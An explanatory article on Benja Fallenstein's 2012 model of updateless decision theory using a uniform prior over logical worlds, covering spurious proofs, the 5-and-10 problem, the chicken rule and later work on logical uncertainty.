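# Benja Fallenstein's 2012 model of updateless decision theory with a prior over logical statements

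## What problem was the model meant to solve?

In a post on the forum LessWrong on 28 August 2012, Benja Fallenstein defined an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. The agent computes a probability for every sentence of arithmetic shorter than a fixed length, then follows the plan with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. The model is a form of updateless decision theory (UDT). Earlier UDT proposals had either left such probabilities undefined or relied on proofs instead.

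### Updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posed this question for an agent that is a computer program and knows its own source code. The program, S, receives a string X containing all its memories and observations, and must output a string Y. Any other program that calls S, or a differently written subroutine with the same behaviour, on the input X will also receive Y. Dai treated the physical world as a program that makes such a call, or as a list of candidate programs if the agent does not know which one it inhabits. The agent must choose the output that makes those programs run the way it prefers. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009, before the theory had its present name.

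The word "updateless" fits because the agent never discards the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier that year. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If an agent that starts with $100 sees heads and updates on the coin, paying just loses it $100. Dai's agent still counts the tails branch. An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays if the predictor is reliable enough.

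In February 2010 Dai revised the agent to choose a whole policy, a full mapping from possible inputs to outputs, instead of an output for the one input it had received. The earlier method can fail when copies of the agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives the input 1 and another the input 2, each must answer A or B, and they win only if their answers differ. Neither copy can ensure this by considering only what to do with its own number. The revised agent, UDT1.1, ranks the policies without using its input, then gives the output that the best policy prescribes for that input. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, both copies choose the same winning policy, such as "A on 1, B on 2".

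McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised theory out formally. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E.

Here E is one way all the world programs might run, U(E) is its utility to the agent, and M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU and, on input X, returns f*(X).

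Nearly all the difficulty comes from M, which Dai called the agent's mathematical intuition. The world programs are deterministic and the agent may have their source code, so what happens under a given policy is a question of logic. A reasoner with unlimited powers could answer it without probabilities, but a real agent has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Dai identified this logical uncertainty as an open problem and assumed a subroutine that could form the required beliefs. Dai called even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder". Dai had not specified how M works, so McAllister could add nothing about it.

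### An agent that looks for proofs

A year later Vladimir Slepnev found a way to do without the missing subroutine, at least in simple cases. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, considered a deterministic program world() that calls a deterministic program agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It proceeds as follows:

1. Search through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
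2. Among the theorems found, pick the one with the highest u.
3. Return the corresponding action a.

Slepnev tried this on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for theories of this type. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and is otherwise empty. An open box always holds $1,000. In the program, the predictor is another call to agent(), so there are short proofs, which don't require looking at the agent's code, that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and the agent takes one box.

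It is odd that this works. The agent is deterministic, so it will take only one of the two actions, and the theorem about the other action has a false premise. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so we need to explain why the agent does not also prove that taking both boxes yields a billion. Slepnev's answer was that if the agent could derive a contradiction from "I take both boxes", it could also derive an arbitrarily high utility from it. The agent would then take both boxes to get that utility, which would make the premise true, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes the peculiarity that the agent controls a program with no parameters, whose code already determines its output.

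The scheme works only if the relevant proofs exist. In December 2011, Slepnev revised it to remove the limit on proof length, an arbitrary constant that could not be derived from the world program. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the agent an imaginary device that answers whether a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves a given sentence. Even so, there may be actions for which PA proves no utility. The agent's instruction in that case is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". One reader proposed assigning such actions a utility of zero. Slepnev agreed that this variant would run but was reluctant to call its choices optimal, and said that the problem often arises in games whose players are not in symmetrical positions.

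Dai later gave a more everyday example, in which an AI must decide whether to spend effort looking for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a hard problem in logic. The answer depends largely on whether P = NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An agent that can't prove this either way cannot rank its options, though a mathematician in the same position would readily give odds.

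### Spurious proofs and the 5-and-10 problem

The agent gets visibly stuck when it lacks a proof, but it can also fail less visibly, by finding a valid proof that leads it to the wrong action. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credited Fallenstein with first pointing out this second problem.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) sets out the standard illustration, the 5-and-10 problem. The agent A can take action a5, which yields a utility of 5, or action a10, which yields 10. It looks for a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the higher one, yet it may still take a5.

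The argument uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA can prove, of some sentence φ, that if φ is provable then φ is true. By the theorem, PA can then prove φ itself. Writing □φ for "PA proves φ" and ⊢ for provability:

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

One might expect PA to vouch for its own proofs across the board. By Löb's theorem it can do so only for sentences it already proves. Now take φ to be "A = a5" and reason inside PA:

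1. If A = a5, the utility is 5. This follows from the world program, and the agent finds the proof.
2. Suppose PA proves A = a5. The agent takes only one action, so PA also proves A ≠ a10.
3. PA then proves "if A = a10, the utility is 0", because the premise is false.
4. If the agent comes upon this proof before the honest one, which gives 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes a5.
5. So if PA proves A = a5, then A = a5.
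6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = a5.

PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, so the agent does take the 5. The theorem behind this mistake is also true, but only because the agent never takes the 10.

Step 4 assumes that the agent knows a good deal about the order of its own search. PA can get from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on it" only if the agent knows that a proof giving 0 for a10, if there is one, comes up before any proof giving another value. Benson-Tilsen observed that the argument cannot work for every agent, because its mirror image would show that the same agent takes the 10, and PA would contradict itself.

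The construction in Slepnev's 2012 post begins with a malicious program that gives the agent a proof. The agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. The program searches for a proof of the sentence X: "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". The alternative actually yields 10. But if X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and both halves of X are true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

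Slepnev then showed that the same thing could happen without malice. If the branch of the world program that pays 10 includes a long calculation, the genuine proof that the alternative is better has to work through it and becomes longer, while the spurious proof ignores that branch and stays about as short as before. Starting with the actions likely to have short proofs seems like a harmless way to save effort, but an agent that does so may find the spurious proof first and choose the worse action. Slepnev concluded that a mathematical intuition module must do more than return valid arguments, although validity might have seemed the only requirement in the original theory.

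### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already supplied a repair, known as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe". By his own account, he stated it explicitly in April 2011. Slepnev's halting-oracle agent applies the rule as its first step. Before comparing utilities, the agent checks for each action a whether PA proves that it will not take a. If such a proof exists, the agent takes a at once.

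If PA is sound, this rule is never triggered. If PA proved A ≠ a, the agent would take a, and PA would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the agent always goes on to compare utilities. With this rule, the 5-and-10 argument fails at step 4. If PA proved that the agent takes the 5, it would also prove that the agent does not take the 10, and the agent would then take the 10.

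In Newcomb's problem, the rule guarantees that each action has exactly one provable utility. If PA proved that one-boxing yields $42 as well as $1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent does not one-box, which PA's soundness rules out. PA, the agent's own proof system, cannot reproduce this argument because it cannot prove its own soundness.

Benson-Tilsen later found that one simple class of agents needs some form of the chicken rule to guarantee the best available action. These agents go through a list of candidate utilities for each action and record the first one that PA proves. If PA refutes an action, every candidate becomes provable, so the agent records the first on the list. The only orderings that guarantee the best available action in every such problem begin, for every action, with a value at least as high as that of any possible outcome. The agent then records that value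 for a refuted action and takes the action, which is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with this result because an agent that plays chicken appears to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and nobody had shown that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

Another problem is that no computer program can implement the oracle, and the rule does not help an agent that finds no proofs. The natural remedy for such an agent is to let it assign probabilities to logical statements, as Dai had wanted from the start, but this brings back the danger of spurious reasoning. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and a probability function that gives 99% to two statements: "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent takes action 2. Both statements are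 then true, the first because its premise is false, so scoring a probability function by how rarely it favours false statements would not expose the flaw in this one.

### August 2012

Fallenstein came to the question of probabilities through self-modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a talk on open problems in AI, the first of which was how an AI could replace itself with a better maximiser of expected utility that trusts as much mathematics as the original does. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein (2012) turned part of this problem into a game against Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter stories. The player starts with a score of one. Quirrell shows the player a computer program, and the player may take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double down. Doubling down doubles the score, but the player makes no further moves. The program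 just accepted makes the next move instead, in response to a new program that Quirrell chooses. Quirrell wants the game to end in self-destruction, so the player should accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs that meet the same two conditions.

Because of Löb's theorem, a player that reasons in PA cannot approve a successor that also relies on PA, since it would have to assume that whatever PA proves is true. One workaround is a ladder of systems, each with axioms stating that the system below it is right. A player on rung 7 will approve a successor on rung 6, but not a copy of itself, so after a fixed number of rounds there are no lower rungs left. Fallenstein proposed a single system that could stand for any rung, soon reported a problem with the proof, and posted a second attempt on 22 August.

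Whether or not that proof holds, the game leaves out part of Yudkowsky's problem. Programs in the game are either safe or unsafe, so the player never has to compare acceptable successors by expected utility. Fallenstein acknowledged this in the post and doubted that the proof's key idea would still work if the game included such comparisons.

In the comments, Dai questioned whether proof was the right setting. Dai asked why an AI that could make sensible decisions while unsure whether P = NP could not also decide to build a successor whose proof system it cannot prove sound. It would weigh the system's power against the risk of error, as a human designer would. Dai saw no reason to assume that an agent with probabilities for mathematical statements would face any equivalent of Löb's theorem.

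Fallenstein was not persuaded that reasoning probabilistically about logic would solve the problem. Yudkowsky, answering a question after the talk, had said that he and Marcello Herreshoff had looked into the idea without seeing how it would help. Fallenstein expected the old difficulties to return in another form once somebody had a proposal concrete enough to test, and did not know what condition on a probability distribution would keep spurious proofs out. The chicken rule was the obvious candidate, but Fallenstein could not yet see how to apply it to probabilities. Fallenstein thought it was hard to say with confidence what probabilistic reasoning about logic could or could not do until somebody had made progress on it.

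The exchange did push Fallenstein to try. So did a paper by the logician Haim Gaifman, "Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to logical statements", after which, Fallenstein wrote, something clicked. Fallenstein then defined the "impossible possible worlds" over which a limited reasoner could spread its probabilities. These worlds may contain contradictions that the agent has not found. Fallenstein wanted probabilities rather than a looser rule for cases without proofs, partly because an agent that does not maximise expected utility over some prior seemed likely to be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

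Fallenstein wanted to understand what maximising expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean even in principle, a narrower aim than solving logical uncertainty. Fallenstein explained this in reply to a reader who objected that the model passed over the hard part. Before building the model, Fallenstein could discuss such agents in words, or model one situation at a time, but could not define an agent precisely enough to prove how it would behave.

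## How does the model assign probabilities to logical statements?

In Fallenstein's model, the agent lists every way of assigning true or false to a finite set of sentences, discards the assignments it can show to be contradictory, and treats the rest as equally likely. The probability of a sentence is the fraction of the remaining assignments in which it is true.

### The definition

The set S contains every sentence of PA shorter than 3^^^3 symbols. One arrow means exponentiation, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. So 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

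A logical world is a subset X of S. The sentences in X are true in that world and all other sentences in S are false. Nothing so far stops a world from containing both a sentence and its negation. Because S is finite, a single enormous sentence, s_X, can describe the whole world. It joins with "and" all the sentences in X and the negations of all the others. A world contradicts PA exactly when PA proves "not s_X". No program can check this for every possible world, so Fallenstein's agent looks only at a fixed number of theorems:

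W = {X ⊆ S : "not s_X" is not among the first 4^^^^4 theorems of PA}.

The number of theorems must be far larger than 3^^^3, because s_X is far longer than any sentence in S. Some contradictory worlds stay in W because their refutations come too late in the list, and these are the impossible possible worlds. W is never empty, since PA is sound and so never refutes the world made up of exactly the true sentences in S.

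Fallenstein chose the uniform distribution on W "for lack of a better idea". The probability of a sentence x is then

P(x) = (number of worlds in W that contain x) / (number of worlds in W).

The probability of y given x is the share of worlds containing x that also contain y. If PA proves x well within the limit, the model excludes every world without x, so x has probability 1. Only sentences that PA cannot decide, either at all or within the limit, can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

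A program can compute all this, since it only has to list a finite number of theorems, go through a finite number of worlds and count. The program can also be short, because 3^^^3 and 4^^^^4 take only a few symbols to write and it needs no giant table of answers. But no physical computer could finish running it. Fallenstein offered the prior as a concrete example that people could try to prove things about, and was unsure whether it was useful even in theory. Fallenstein thought the definition of logical worlds was the more promising tool.

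In Fallenstein's other description of W, the agent begins with the uniform distribution over all subsets of S, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each sentence, and then makes a Bayesian update on the theorems. Most later proposals do not use a Bayesian update to take in proofs. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem with Scott Garrabrant, reported in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* that this was true of every prior they had devised.

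A puzzle by Paul Christiano, which Demski retold, shows why the difference matters. Two agents share a prior and want to know whether some property holds for every number. They share a machine that checks one number at a time and gets slower as the numbers grow. The more powerful agent has already proved the small cases, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them, while the weaker agent can update on each one. The weaker agent may therefore become more confident of a true generalisation. The puzzle disappears if proving a case raises the probability of the generalisation as much as observing it does. In Fallenstein's model, proof and observation have the same effect because each eliminates the worlds in which that case fails.

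### An example with three sentences

The following example, which is not in Fallenstein's post, shows how the counting works. Let S contain only a, b and "a implies b", where a and b are sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved in PA. There are eight worlds. Truth tables rule out four of them, and a proof of "a implies b" rules out one more.

| a | b | a implies b | After truth tables | After PA proves "a implies b" |
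|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | remains | remains |
| true | true | false | out | out |
| true | false | true | out | out |
| true | false | false | remains | out |
| false | true | true | remains | remains |
| false | true | false | out | out |
| false | false | true | remains | remains |
| false | false | false | out | out |

Before the proof, b is true in one of the two worlds where a is true, so the probability of b given a is 1/2. After the proof it is 1, as it should be. But the proof also lowers the probability of a from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises that of b from 1/2 to 2/3.

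There is a reasonable case for lowering the probability of a when b is found to follow from it, since a must then be false if b is. Demski gave a real example in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016). By the Banach–Tarski paradox, the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident of the axiom.

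The drop also satisfies a condition that Garrabrant proposed in *The Two-Update Problem: Monotonicity*, that learning the consequences of a sentence should never make the sentence less likely. The probability of a fell after learning "a implies b", which is not itself a consequence of a. If PA then proves b, two worlds remain and the probability of a returns to 1/2.

The size of the drop is harder to defend. Suppose the agent learns that a implies each of ten unrelated sentences like b, and knows nothing else about them. The sentence a is true in one remaining world and false in 1,024, so its probability is 1/1,025. Each new consequence halves the odds of a, however many came before. Demski objected to this feature of coin-toss priors in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*, arguing that the probability of a fixed sentence should move less and less as proofs about it accumulate.

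A reader of Fallenstein's post suspected another bias. Long "or" statements are easier to satisfy than short ones, so the reader suggested that worlds that make them true should perhaps get more weight. The counting already does this to some extent. Once the agent has applied the truth tables, an "or" of ten otherwise unconstrained sentences is true in 1,023 of every 1,024 worlds. Fallenstein allowed that some systematic bias might remain and had no argument that the uniform prior was a good choice.

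### What happens as the limits grow

The numbers 3^^^3 and 4^^^^4 are arbitrary, so ideally the probabilities would not depend much on them. A reader asked whether the probability of an undecidable sentence such as Con(PA) (the statement that PA is consistent) converges as the agent considers more proofs. It clearly does for sentences that PA proves or refutes.

If S stays fixed, the probabilities stop changing once every world that PA can refute has been refuted. This happens at a finite place in the list, because there are only finitely many worlds and each refutable one has a refutation somewhere in the list. Fallenstein warned that the agent's own probabilities may be far from these final values. PA can simulate the agent and prove what it returns, so in the limit every policy but one has probability 0. The agent has to compare policies while it still gives each of them a positive probability.

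Fallenstein then asked whether those final values settle as S grows, but had no answer. An example, again not from the post, shows why they might not. If S contains only Con(PA), its probability is 1/2, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. Adding the sentence "PA proves that PA is inconsistent" raises the probability to 2/3. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the new sentence must be true wherever Con(PA) is false, but PA leaves it undecided where Con(PA) is true. That makes three worlds, two of which contain Con(PA). Adding Rosser's sentence, a variant of Gödel's, then brings the probability back to 1/2. Rosser's sentence follows from Con(PA) but is undecided if Con(PA) is false, so there are now two worlds on each side. The probability of Con(PA) thus depends on which other sentences are in S, even when the truth tables and PA have been fully applied.

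The same example shows why the encoding of sentences matters, another point the reader raised: the encoding determines which sentences are short enough to be in S. Fallenstein expected that very strange encodings could cause problems at a fixed size. Fallenstein guessed that the best one could hope for was a result like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant.

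The result also depends on whether S or the number of theorems grows first. Fallenstein saw no reason to expect the two orders to agree. If the number of theorems stays fixed while S grows, every s_X eventually becomes too long for "not s_X" to be in the list. No world is ruled out, so every sentence, even "0 = 0", has probability 1/2.

The model cannot avoid limits by starting with coin tosses for all the sentences of PA, because the Bayesian update would require dividing by zero. A world would be an infinite sequence of tosses, one for each sentence, and the agent would condition on the sequence being a complete, consistent theory that extends PA. Fallenstein worked out that this event has a well-defined probability, but that it is zero, because all of PA's infinitely many theorems would have to come up heads. Some other distribution might still assign all its probability to complete theories,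 but a Bayesian update on coin tosses cannot produce it. Demski ran into the same problem and, in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3*, looked for richer starting distributions that give logic a positive probability.

Infinite theories also cause trouble outside of coin tosses. In *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, Garrabrant (2015) considered functions that give the probability of a sentence s conditional on any consistent theory, including an infinite one. Such a function must obey the usual laws of probability, and learning consequences of s must not lower the probability of s. Garrabrant proved that any such function must sometimes give probability 1 to a sentence that the theory does not prove. The proof starts with an undecided sentence s and keeps adding statements of the form "s implies r", choosing r each time so that the odds of s at least halve. After infinitely many steps,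 the probability of s must be 0 or 1 under either the initial theory or the final one, although neither theory decides s.

János Kramár replied that there might be no program that could list the resulting theory, and doubted that a good prior had to handle such theories. Fallenstein commented that the obstacle seemed to be that the function's own probabilities are not computable. This was worrying because an agent should be able to reason about computations larger than its own, but it also made the problem look like one of self-reference.

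A commenter on the 2012 post suggested a way round the limit for S, by measuring what might be called a degree of consistency. Choose a sentence y at random, favouring short ones, and define the probability of x as

P(PA + x + y is consistent, given that PA + y is consistent).

This gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything it refutes, and the commenter thought Fallenstein's definition could approximate it. As written, however, the definition is not a probability distribution. If PA leaves x undecided, many choices of y are consistent both with x and with "not x" and count towards both, so the two values add up to more than 1.

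Another reader questioned whether the prior needed to build in PA. Starting from a much weaker theory might suffice if the prior was flexible enough to learn the structure of arithmetic from the results of computations.

### Kosoy's version and Demski's argument

Vanessa Kosoy (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, arrived at nearly the same prior, then noticed the resemblance and credited Fallenstein. Kosoy's version replaces the two limits with a single number D, the "depth of analysis", and covers all the sentences of a formal system at once. Let P_0 be the distribution that tosses a fair coin for each sentence. Then

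P_D(s) = P_0(s, given that the assignment contains no contradiction of length D or less).

This is like tossing all the coins and starting again whenever a short contradiction turns up. Only finitely many sentences can take part in a contradiction of length D, so the condition has a positive probability, which avoids the division by zero. Any sentence longer than D keeps its probability of 1/2. Kosoy's test still works with infinitely many sentences because it looks for a contradiction among any few of them, rather than a refutation of the whole world.

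Having infinitely many sentences complicates expected values. The natural formula for the expectation of an unknown number u multiplies each possible value by the probability that u equals it and adds up the results. This sum diverges because the sentence "u equals this value" has probability 1/2 when the value has a very long description. Kosoy instead assumed that u lies between 0 and 1 and added up the place values of its binary digits, each multiplied by the probability that the digit is 1.

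Kosoy did not know whether P_D(s) converges for every s as D grows. In the comments on the post, Demski argued that it does not. Take an undecided sentence a with probability 1/2, and a sentence c such that neither c nor "c implies a" has yet appeared in a contradiction. The sentences c, "c implies a" and "not a" cannot all be true, but a quarter of the assignments in which a is false make both c and "c implies a" true. Ruling these out reduces the share with a false from 1/2 to 3/8 and leaves the share with a true at 1/2, so the probability of a becomes (1/2)/(7/8), or 4/7. Later eliminations may bring it back to 1/2, but there is always another new c that can push it to 4/7 again. Demski's algebra for the mirror-image case, in which the contradiction counts against a, suggested that the only possible limits were 0 and 1.

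Kosoy doubted this, because the argument seemed to apply to any language. If a language has an extra symbol that no axiom mentions, and a is the sentence consisting of that symbol, then every consistent assignment with a true has a counterpart with a false, so the probability ought to stay at 1/2. Demski at first took this as support, because if the only possible limits were 0 and 1, and symmetry ruled out both, the probability could not converge. Kosoy answered that the symmetry holds, at least approximately, at every depth and not only in the limit. The counterpart of Demski's contradiction is c, "c implies not a" and a, which is about as long and moves the probability the other way. The agent should therefore find both or neither at any given D. This answer works well for a symbol with no axioms, but an ordinary undecidable sentence need not have this symmetry.

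Demski later restated the argument more simply in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*. Any sentence a implies "a or b". If "a or b" has not come up before, ruling out the assignments that violate this implication halves the odds of a. Similarly, "a and b" implies a, which doubles the odds of a if "a and b" is new. Since b can be any of infinitely many sentences, the odds never stop changing, and anyone who controls the order of the proofs can drive them towards 0 or 1.

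The halving happens only if the model uses just part of what logic implies about the new sentence. There are eight ways to assign truth values to a, b and "a or b", four with a true and four with a false. The proof that a implies "a or b" rules out two with a true, making the odds 2 to 4. But when a is false, "a or b" must have the same truth value as b, which rules out two of the other four and returns the odds to even. The same happens with "a and b", and with "c implies a" in the earlier argument. For Fallenstein's fixed S with enough theorems, all these constraints apply together, so adding a compound of sentences already in S does not change their probabilities.

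*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that respecting truth tables is not enough to remove the problem. It includes a theorem, whose proof Demski credited mainly to Garrabrant, about any computable prior that respects all truth-table relations and gives no theorem of PA probability zero. If such a prior gives a sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone can push that probability as high or as low as they like by choosing which theorems of PA to show the agent, without telling it anything false.

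The proof uses the fact that no program can separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes. If the agent, supposing a, gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, its probabilities would separate them. So there is a theorem t to which the agent gives a probability of at most 1/2, supposing a. Since t is a theorem, so is "a implies t". When the troublemaker shows the agent this implication, it removes at least half the probability of the cases where a is true and none of the probability of those where a is false, so the odds of a fall by at least half. The troublemaker then finds another such t and repeats the process. It can raise the odds in a similar way.

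This theorem covers a coin-toss prior that obeys truth tables from the start, but it lets an adversary choose the theorems. Fallenstein's agent instead works through a fixed list, and in the limit Fallenstein asked about, it uses every relevant theorem for one S before moving on to a larger one. Showing the agent t itself, for instance, would undo the effect of showing it "a implies t". None of these arguments establishes whether Fallenstein's probabilities converge as S grows. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a different prior, by Sam Eisenstat, that converges whatever the order of the proofs.

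### Whether the prior avoids the hard part

One reader accused Fallenstein of "sweeping the hard work under a rug". A limited reasoner has to reconcile the probabilities it gets from short proofs with the certainties it would get from long ones. In the model, a refutation within the first 4^^^^4 theorems eliminates a world, but one just after that has no effect. The model includes no method for a smaller agent to make good guesses about what it has yet to prove.

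Fallenstein described the uniform prior as a possible stand-in for a better prior over the same worlds, and would not have used it even for counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, Nesov's variant in which a distant digit of pi replaces the coin toss. For that problem, Fallenstein would keep the definition of the worlds and leave the prior unspecified, apart from an "obvious assumption" about high digits of pi, presumably that each value is equally likely. Fallenstein added, on second thoughts, that this problem would still not be the easiest one to formalise.

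## How does the agent decide, and does its reasoning hold up?

Fallenstein's agent scores each policy by its average utility across the logical worlds where the agent follows it, then follows the policy with the highest score. Fallenstein proved that these averages always exist. It is less clear whether they are good estimates of what would happen under each policy, and some later examples suggest that they can be badly wrong.

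### The algorithm

Two variables specify a decision problem. The variable `actions` gives the outputs allowed for each input. In Dai's problem with two copies that have to answer differently, the inputs are 1 and 2, and each allows A or B. The variable `worlds` is a list of the physical worlds the agent might inhabit, each described by a triple (p, U, us):

- p is the probability that the agent is in that world.
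- U is the source code of a program that simulates the world and returns the agent's utility.
- us is a list of the values U might return.

The physical worlds represent what the agent doesn't know about its surroundings, with probabilities given in the problem. The logical worlds in W represent what it doesn't know about the output of programs, including U and the agent itself. Counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin has two physical worlds, heads and tails, each with p = 1/2. If a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, one physical world is enough, and W represents the uncertainty about the digit.

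On a given input, the agent does the following:

1. List every policy m. Dai's problem has four: AA, AB, BA and BB.
2. Play chicken. If P("the agent follows m") = 0 for some m, return the output that m prescribes for the input.
3. Otherwise, compute the expected utility of each policy: EU(m) = Σ p · u · P(U() = u, given that the agent follows m), summed over every triple in `worlds` and every u in its list us.
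4. Choose the policy with the highest EU. If several tie, choose the one that comes first in dictionary order.
5. Return the output that this policy prescribes for the input.

Step 3 needs logical probabilities, which one reader questioned, because the agent can't choose a policy just by running the program U. U may call the agent, so an agent that ran U to decide could end up calling itself forever. Even if the run finished, it would give only the utility of the policy the agent actually follows, and the agent has to compare that policy with the others.

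### The 5-and-10 problem with numbers

This example, which is not in Fallenstein's post, applies the algorithm to the choice between 5 and 10. There is one physical world, and us contains 5 and 10. Suppose PA has proved that the agent takes exactly one of the two amounts and that U returns exactly one of the two values. If we ignore all other sentences, four logical worlds remain, one for each combination of amount taken and value returned. The results depend on what else PA has proved within the limit.

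| Proved within the limit | Worlds left | EU of taking 5 | EU of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take 5, get 5" and "take 10, get 10" | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| only "take 5, get 5" | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| only "take 10, get 10" | 3 | 7.5 | 10 |
| neither | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The agent takes the 10 in the first three cases. In the last case, it falls back on dictionary order, which puts "take 10" before "take 5" only because the character 1 sorts before 5.

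An agent that needs a proof for each action does worse in the second case. Slepnev's 2011 agent can't assign a utility to taking the 10. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the current outcome. That agent would take the 5, because it can't prove anything about the other amount.

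Fallenstein's agent gets this case right partly by luck, because its estimate of 7.5 for taking the 10 is the average of the values in the list us. The model only requires that U return something on the list, so the list may contain values that never occur. If us were 0, 1, 5 and 10, the estimate would drop to 4, and the agent would take the 5.

The second case also shows why the agent uses conditional probabilities instead of the probabilities of "if … then" statements. "If the agent takes 10, U returns 5" is true in two of the three worlds, and so is "if the agent takes 10, U returns 10". Both are true in the world where the agent takes the 5, because their premise is false there. Conditional probabilities count only the worlds where the agent takes the 10, so each value has probability 1/2.

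### What Fallenstein proved

Step 3 divides by the probability that the agent follows m, so that probability must not be 0. Fallenstein argues that step 2 is never triggered. If it were triggered for some policy m, it would be triggered on every input, so the agent would follow m. The sentence "the agent follows m" would then be true in the true world, which is always in W because PA is sound, so the sentence's probability could not be 0.

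This solves the original 5-and-10 problem. "Take 5, get 5" and "take 10, get 10" both have proofs well within the limit, so the agent values the two actions at 5 and 10. There could not also be a spurious proof within the limit that taking the 10 yields 0, because the two proofs about taking the 10 would together eliminate every world where the agent takes it, and step 2 would apply.

PA cannot reproduce the argument about step 2, because that argument relies on PA's soundness. A proof in PA could still show that step 2 doesn't fire by simulating the whole calculation, but it would be far too long to be among the agent's first 4^^^^4 theorems.

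The agent always halts with an allowed output, because its calculations, though enormous, contain no unlimited search, and both step 2 and step 5 return something that a listed policy prescribes. This argument doesn't depend on whether step 2 fires, so PA can prove this without assuming its own soundness. The post has one small gap, which is that P would be zero divided by zero if W were empty. PA can't rule out an empty W by appealing to its own soundness, but setting P to 0 in that case would be enough, since step 2 would then fire and return an allowed output.

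It matters that PA can prove that the agent always halts with an allowed output, and not only that this is true. Fallenstein assumed that PA has a proof, much shorter than the limit, that if the agent always halts with an allowed output, each U halts with a value on its list. PA can therefore prove that each U does so, which eliminates the logical worlds in which U returns nothing on its list. Short contradictions eliminate those in which it returns two values at once. In every remaining world, U returns exactly one listed value, so the conditional probabilities in step 3 add up to 1. If PA could not prove that the agent halts, U might have no value in some worlds, and a policy could look worse only because many of its worlds had no utility to count.

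### Keeping every policy possible

The agent follows only one policy, so its estimates for all the others come from impossible possible worlds. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defends conditioning on a policy that the agent will not follow. An agent that doesn't know its own policy can sensibly condition on "I follow this policy", because to that agent the sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology.

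The chicken rule keeps the probability of each policy above zero, but not necessarily by much. Benson-Tilsen warned that the rule might guarantee only an infinitesimal probability in a framework that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2013. In that framework, described in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a system can reason about its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly.

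A commenter on that post showed how this could mislead an agent. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B yields 5. The agent can give G a probability of 0.1, which would make A worth about 9. But if the probability of taking A is smaller than any ordinary fraction, the framework allows the probability of G given A to be above 0.5. The agent then values A at less than 5 and takes B.

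Fallenstein's 2012 model has no infinitesimal probabilities, because W is finite and every probability is a number of worlds divided by |W|. Any nonzero probability is therefore at least 1/|W|, which makes the division valid, but the resulting estimate can still be unreliable. In principle, only one world could remain for a policy, and the policy's expected utility would then depend entirely on the values that the programs U happened to have in that world.

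In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Kosoy instead gives each action its own depth of analysis. An action's value is its conditional expected utility at the greatest depth where the action still has a positive probability. If the probability stays positive at every depth, Kosoy takes the limit of the conditional expected utility as depth increases.

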